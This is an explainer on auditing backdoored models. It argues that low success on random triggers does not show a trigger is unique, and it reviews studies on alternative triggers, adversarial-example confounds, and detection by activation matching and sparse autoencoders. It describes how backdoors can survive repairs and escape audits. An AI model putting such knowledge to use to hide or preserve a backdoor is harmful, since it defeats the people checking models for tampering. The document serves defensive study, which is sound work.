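Some filters, such as ONION, can be used without knowing the trigger. ONION removes words that look out of place. It cut the SteerEdit backdoor's attack success rate from 53.5% to 14.5%. The best defence in that experiment cut it to 10.6%, still well above the unedited model's 1.0%. A filter for odd words would probably do little against a trigger that is a common word, like "here".

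After installing any filter, the defender should repeat the whole comparison with the filter running, including the no-trigger baseline, pieces of the trigger and new random triggers. Testing only the known string shows little more than whether the filter recognises it. The same applies to a repair that changes the model's weights. Li and colleagues used the strings from their search to choose which neurons to weaken, then tested the repaired models on the original triggers as well, which is a much harder test than reusing those strings.

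## What low success on random triggers does not prove

Suppose "Copper lantern:" makes a model comply with 96% of harmful requests, and none of 1,000 random triggers makes it comply with any of them. This is about as good a result as a specificity test can give, but billions of other strings might activate the backdoor.

### The average and the worst case

The random-trigger success rate estimates an average. If $P$ is the distribution of the controls and $S(r)$ is the success rate of the trigger $r$, then

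$$\text{average}=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P}\,[S(r)],\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_{r}\,S(r)$$

Testing random triggers gives a good estimate of the average success rate, which is how often someone would activate the backdoor by accident with a randomly drawn string. It gives very little information about the worst case, where someone deliberately looks for a string that works, because a few perfect triggers among trillions of useless ones have almost no effect on the average.

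Suppose the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and "Copper lantern:" takes up three of them. The number of possible three-token strings is

$$50{,}000^3=1.25\times10^{14}$$

Of these, $3\times49{,}999$, or about 150,000, differ from the trigger in exactly one token. A random draw has about a 1.2 in a billion chance of being one of them, so 1,000 draws have about a one in a million chance of including any. The tester would need about 580 million draws for an even chance of including at least one.

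All 150,000 of these strings could therefore work perfectly, and the measured success rate on random triggers would almost certainly still be zero. The chance that the test includes any of them is even smaller with a larger vocabulary. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses models with vocabularies of about 128,000 and 151,000 tokens. With 151,000 tokens, the chance falls to about one in 7.6 million. If the tester rejects controls that share a token with the trigger, the chance is zero.

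Testing near variants can find other strings that work, but only ones that resemble the trigger. Others might look nothing like it. If 1,000 random strings all fail, the bound for zero events still allows up to 0.3% of all strings, or about 370 billion, to work. So random controls can show that a typical string doesn't activate the backdoor, but not that the trigger is unique.

### Patches built without knowing the trigger

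Experiments on image classifiers suggest that other triggers are common. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, tried to control backdoored classifiers without the original trigger or the training data. They built the backdoors with three attacks, all using the same 30×30 patch of random colours as the trigger. The classifiers sorted ImageNet photographs into two or five classes.

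The researchers used an automated search to alter some test photographs. A person then picked out suspicious areas of colour and turned them into new patches. As a control, the researchers also cut patches at random from the altered photographs.

| Attack | Classes | Original trigger (%) | Random patches (%) | Patch built by search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 2 | 91.60 | 20.39 | 98.80 |
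| BadNet | 5 | 72.60 | 11.02 | 89.20 |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00 | 14.93 | 99.80 |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55 | 14.32 | 82.30 |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.00 | 8.23 | 93.80 |
| Clean label | 5 | 58.95 | 18.02 | 67.90 |

For every classifier, the search produced a patch that worked better than the original trigger. A tester who tried only the random patches would have found the original trigger ahead by 41 to 82 points and concluded that these backdoors were fairly specific.

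The size of that advantage is uncertain because the researchers used only 50 test images for the two-class models and 200 for the five-class ones. The table also seems to give the best patch for each model, which favours the search. But even a patch that worked only as well as the original trigger would show that the trigger isn't unique.

A patch can work without resembling the trigger. In another experiment, the trigger was black and white, colours that also occur naturally in photographs of pandas, and it succeeded 75.8% of the time. Two patches from the search looked like noise but succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time.

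Later searches often found patterns closer to the original. *UNICORN* (2023) reconstructs triggers from ten clean images per class. For a backdoor with a yellow patch in the upper right corner, it found a similar but not identical patch of the same colour in the same position. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) needed only one image to reconstruct patterns with close to 100% success on ImageNet classifiers. They report that these patterns closely matched the true triggers. These results are weaker evidence against uniqueness, because a backdoor that tolerates small changes to its trigger would also produce them.

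### A different pattern for every image

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, published in March 2026, tests the broader claim that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers. It covers two network architectures, three datasets of small photographs and four kinds of trigger: a white square, a faint Hello Kitty image blended into the photograph, a slight warp of the image, and a pattern computed for each image.

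On clean models, the original triggers produced the target label at about the chance rate of 10%, 1% or 0.5%, depending on the number of classes. On backdoored models, a standard search for small changes to an image that produce the target label often succeeded. The table gives its success rate on one architecture with changes limited to 8 or 32 out of 255 per pixel value.

| Images and limit per pixel | White square (%) | Blended image (%) | Warping (%) | Computed pattern (%) |
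|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 98.18 | 96.99 | 99.07 | 22.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 99.89 | 99.67 | 100.0 | 93.63 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 75.19 | 72.90 | 83.05 | 7.14 |
| CIFAR-100, 32 | 98.37 | 95.48 | 99.17 | 82.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 8 | 34.49 | 91.50 | 50.56 | 10.70 |
| TinyImageNet, 32 | 93.20 | 98.08 | 96.36 | 68.80 |

The search succeeded only when it was aimed at the backdoor's target label. When it was set to cause any misclassification, that label was among the least common results, appearing only 1.03% of the time for the warping backdoor on CIFAR-10. A tester who relied on an untargeted search could therefore miss how easily a targeted search produces the target label.

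These success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, who put the same patch on many photographs. The search in the 2026 paper computes a new change for each image. Let $s(x,r)$ be 1 if the pattern $r$ produces the payload on the image $x$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images,

$$\max_r\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i,r)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_r\;s(x_i,r)$$

The left side is the success rate of the best single trigger. The right side is the highest success rate possible when the search can use a different pattern for each image. If ten patterns each work on only one of ten images, a different one each time, the left side is 10% and the right side is 100%.

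A 99% success rate for the search doesn't show that any one alternative trigger works on 99% of images. The paper acknowledges that a single pattern that works on many inputs would be the strongest evidence for its view, and leaves finding one to future work.

### The adversarial-example objection

Targeted searches also find altered inputs that fool models with no backdoor. These inputs are called adversarial examples, and most ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to them. A pattern found by searching a backdoored model may therefore exploit a weakness the model would have had without the backdoor.

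Fixed changes can also work on clean models, as per-image changes do. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for fixed changes that cause many inputs to get the same wrong label. They found 315 of these "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model.

Finding an effective fixed pattern isn't enough to show that a model has been poisoned, because unpoisoned models can respond to such patterns too. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made a standard classifier give the same label to 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a text classifier's verdict on 90% of film reviews. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, which Tao and colleagues attribute mainly to the make-up of the training data.

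To answer this objection, a researcher has to run the same search on clean models, as Sun and colleagues did. In one of their tests, volunteers used the method to examine 50 TrojAI classifiers, some clean and some poisoned. The success rates of the volunteers' patches and of random patches give a version of the four-cell comparison.

| | Patches built by volunteers (%) | Random patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
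| Poisoned classifiers | 97 | 8 |
| Clean classifiers | 6 | 3 |

The contrast is (97 − 8) − (6 − 3) = 86 points, which is good evidence that poisoning created most of the weakness this search exploits. The evidence covers only one kind of search, used by five people on the simplest set of TrojAI models. Tao and colleagues' results show that other searches can find effective patches in clean models.

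*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested the original triggers on clean models and concluded that clean models have no inherent "backdoor region". But those triggers were fixed patterns, not fitted to the clean models, so their failure doesn't show that a search would fail. Because the paper reports no search on clean models, it remains unclear how much of the search's success comes from the backdoor.

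### The reply from feature space

The paper recognises that a targeted search might find a shortcut that has nothing to do with the backdoor. Its reply is a second search that also has to change the model's internal representation in the same way as the original trigger. The researchers take the representation just before the final classification layer, called the feature vector, and average it over clean images ($\mu_{\text{clean}}$) and over the same images with the trigger ($\mu_{\text{trigger}}$). The "backdoor direction" is

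$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

The new search favours changes that produce the target label and move the feature vector along $d$. The argument is that a pattern with the same internal effect as the trigger activates the same backdoor.

To check the direction $d$, the researchers moved the feature vectors of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it without changing the images. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's shift and to nearly 100% at the full shift, so moving along $d$ is enough to produce the payload.

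The guided search succeeded between 63% and 100% of the time across 24 combinations of images, architecture and trigger, and it succeeded more often than the original trigger in 19 of them. On one CIFAR-10 model, for example, the guided search succeeded 100% of the time and the original warping trigger 60.29%.

However, $d$ may not be specific to the backdoor. The trigger makes the model classify images as the target label, so the difference between triggered and clean images probably includes whatever the final layer normally uses to assign that label. If the target is "dog", moving along $d$ may partly make an image's representation more like that of a dog. An ordinary adversarial example aimed at "dog" would then move along $d$ too. Measuring how far photographs of real dogs lie in this direction would help check this.

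The paper's definition of the backdoor region doesn't help, because it includes every feature vector that the model classifies as the target label. The region therefore contains any successful adversarial example, as well as ordinary photographs of the target class.

The results of the two searches add to this doubt. The guided search always followed $d$ more closely, as intended, but the paper describes the unguided search's alignment as similar. It concludes that the backdoor region is large enough for different searches to reach it. Alignment with $d$ may instead mostly reflect movement towards the target label, in which case it can't distinguish alternative triggers from ordinary adversarial examples.

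The paper also argues that many images must share nearly the same feature vector, because the vector has 512 numbers while even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. This makes it plausible that several patterns have the same internal effect. The argument doesn't show that the patterns found by the search depend on the poisoned training, since clean networks compress images in the same way.

The tests of repaired models have the same gap. Two repair methods cut the original triggers' success on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%, but the guided search still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the backdoor survived the repair. But a clean model might be just as vulnerable to the search, in which case the repair would have removed everything the poisoning added.

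Two further tests would largely settle the question. The researchers could run the searches on clean models with the same pixel limits, and they could run them on the backdoored models with the other labels as targets. If the backdoor's label were much easier to reach than the others, and only in the backdoored models, the backdoor would be the likely cause. Without these tests, the feature-space constraint makes the paper's explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the objection.

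The distinction may not matter much to someone worried only about misuse, since an attacker can exploit either kind of weakness. It does matter for trigger specificity, which is a claim about what the model learned from the poisoned training.

### Strings that work but aren't the planted trigger

The same problem occurs in language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

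The organisers used one score to measure how closely the model's output for a contestant's string matched the target text. The other score, called recall, used shared word sequences to compare each planted trigger with the most similar string the contestant submitted.

Contestants found it much easier to produce the target text than to recover the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17. Randomly sampled sentences scored 0.14 because some word sequences match by chance. Most of the strings that worked were therefore worded differently from the planted triggers.

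The strings are evidence against uniqueness only if they used the backdoors. A search can also find strings that make a clean model produce a chosen text, so strings such as "DEV grpcCONS" in the pruning study by Li and colleagues may not have used a backdoor either. Maloyan and colleagues suggest using differences between the original and fine-tuned models to separate intended triggers from unintended ones.

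Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a verification stage to tell real triggers from adversarial strings that behave similarly. After a search proposes a trigger, they test it with special perturbations and with prompts reworded to keep their meaning. They consider this stage critical and report promising results. However, it depends on the two kinds of string reacting differently to these changes, so a very robust adversarial string might pass as a real trigger.

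### Why the test can't find an unknown backdoor

The comparison with random triggers requires a known trigger. If an auditor has only a suspicious model and tries 1,000 random strings, they will almost certainly all fail whether the model is clean or has a highly specific backdoor, so their failure does not show that the model is clean. The auditor may not know the payload either, and could overlook it even if it appeared.

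Letting the model write freely doesn't necessarily reveal the backdoor. In September 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this on a model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the model might have memorised some of them and repeated them unprompted. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor.

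That question wouldn't activate the backdoor, because it doesn't express obsession. It may not even come from the poisoned training, since Harry Potter is a common subject and a clean model might write such a question about as often. With one relevant text in 512, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 1.1%, so detecting a difference would take a great many texts from a clean reference model.

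The paper's method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then scores inputs by how much the two models still differ on them. This made the Harry Potter question easier to notice, ranking it second among the 512 texts. The texts ranked first and third were a number and a line of arithmetic, so an auditor would still have had to guess which one mattered.

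The method works better for triggers with a meaning, because prompts about related subjects also get high scores. In the main test, prompts about Harry Potter stood out even though they lacked the obsessive tone. An arbitrary string has no related subjects. For two models with memorised strings as triggers, harmful requests, such as those for help with explosives, scored highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the strings.

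### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the payload

Looking inside a model can show how a known trigger works, which a success rate can't. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continue English text in French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

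To find features that detect a trigger, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of the pretraining data. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else. To test whether features controlled the language, they removed the features from triggered prompts or strengthened them in prompts without a trigger.

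The table shows results from one layer of the larger model. The attention component moves information between tokens, and the residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer. The German figure for adding features is the best result from several autoencoders.

| Language and location | Best F1 | Switches language when a feature is added (%) | Switches after the trigger, before and after removing features (%) |
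|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 1 | no drop |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 89 | 82 → 3 |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0 | 92 → 0 |

The attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly but had almost no control over the payload. The residual-stream features did control the payload, at least in French. Removing the German features stopped the switch to German, but adding one never caused the switch, perhaps because the model had seen much less German than French in training. An auditor who found only the attention feature could easily mistake it for the backdoor's mechanism.

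Some features reflect the payload instead of the trigger. In the last layer, the best French feature responded to 95% of triggered prompts, but its F1 was only 0.32 because it also responded to a lot of other text. It mainly made common French words more likely. Removing the selected features from that layer didn't reduce switching to French, which suggests that earlier layers had already determined the switch.

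A high F1 score, like a high attack success rate (ASR) measured without wrong triggers, does not show that a feature responds to only one trigger. The comparison prompts included no other Latin phrases, so a feature with a perfect score might respond to any Latin phrase at the end of a prompt. In 13 of 27 layers of the larger model, at least one feature scored 0.8 or more for both the French and the German trigger. Such features may detect something that the two phrases have in common. Running the autoencoder on random Latin phrases would show how specific the features are.

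Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without the triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the triggers might have to. These autoencoders still contained features that could switch the language, but they conclude that tracing the path from trigger to payload requires comparisons that include the trigger. The method is therefore better suited to explaining a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

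Removing features could also help answer the adversarial-example objection. A researcher could find the features whose removal stops the correct trigger from working, remove them, and test the patterns found by search. If those patterns also stopped working while adversarial examples aimed at other labels still worked, the patterns would probably depend on the backdoor. This would be stronger evidence than alignment with a direction because it would test whether the patterns rely on the same internal features as the trigger.
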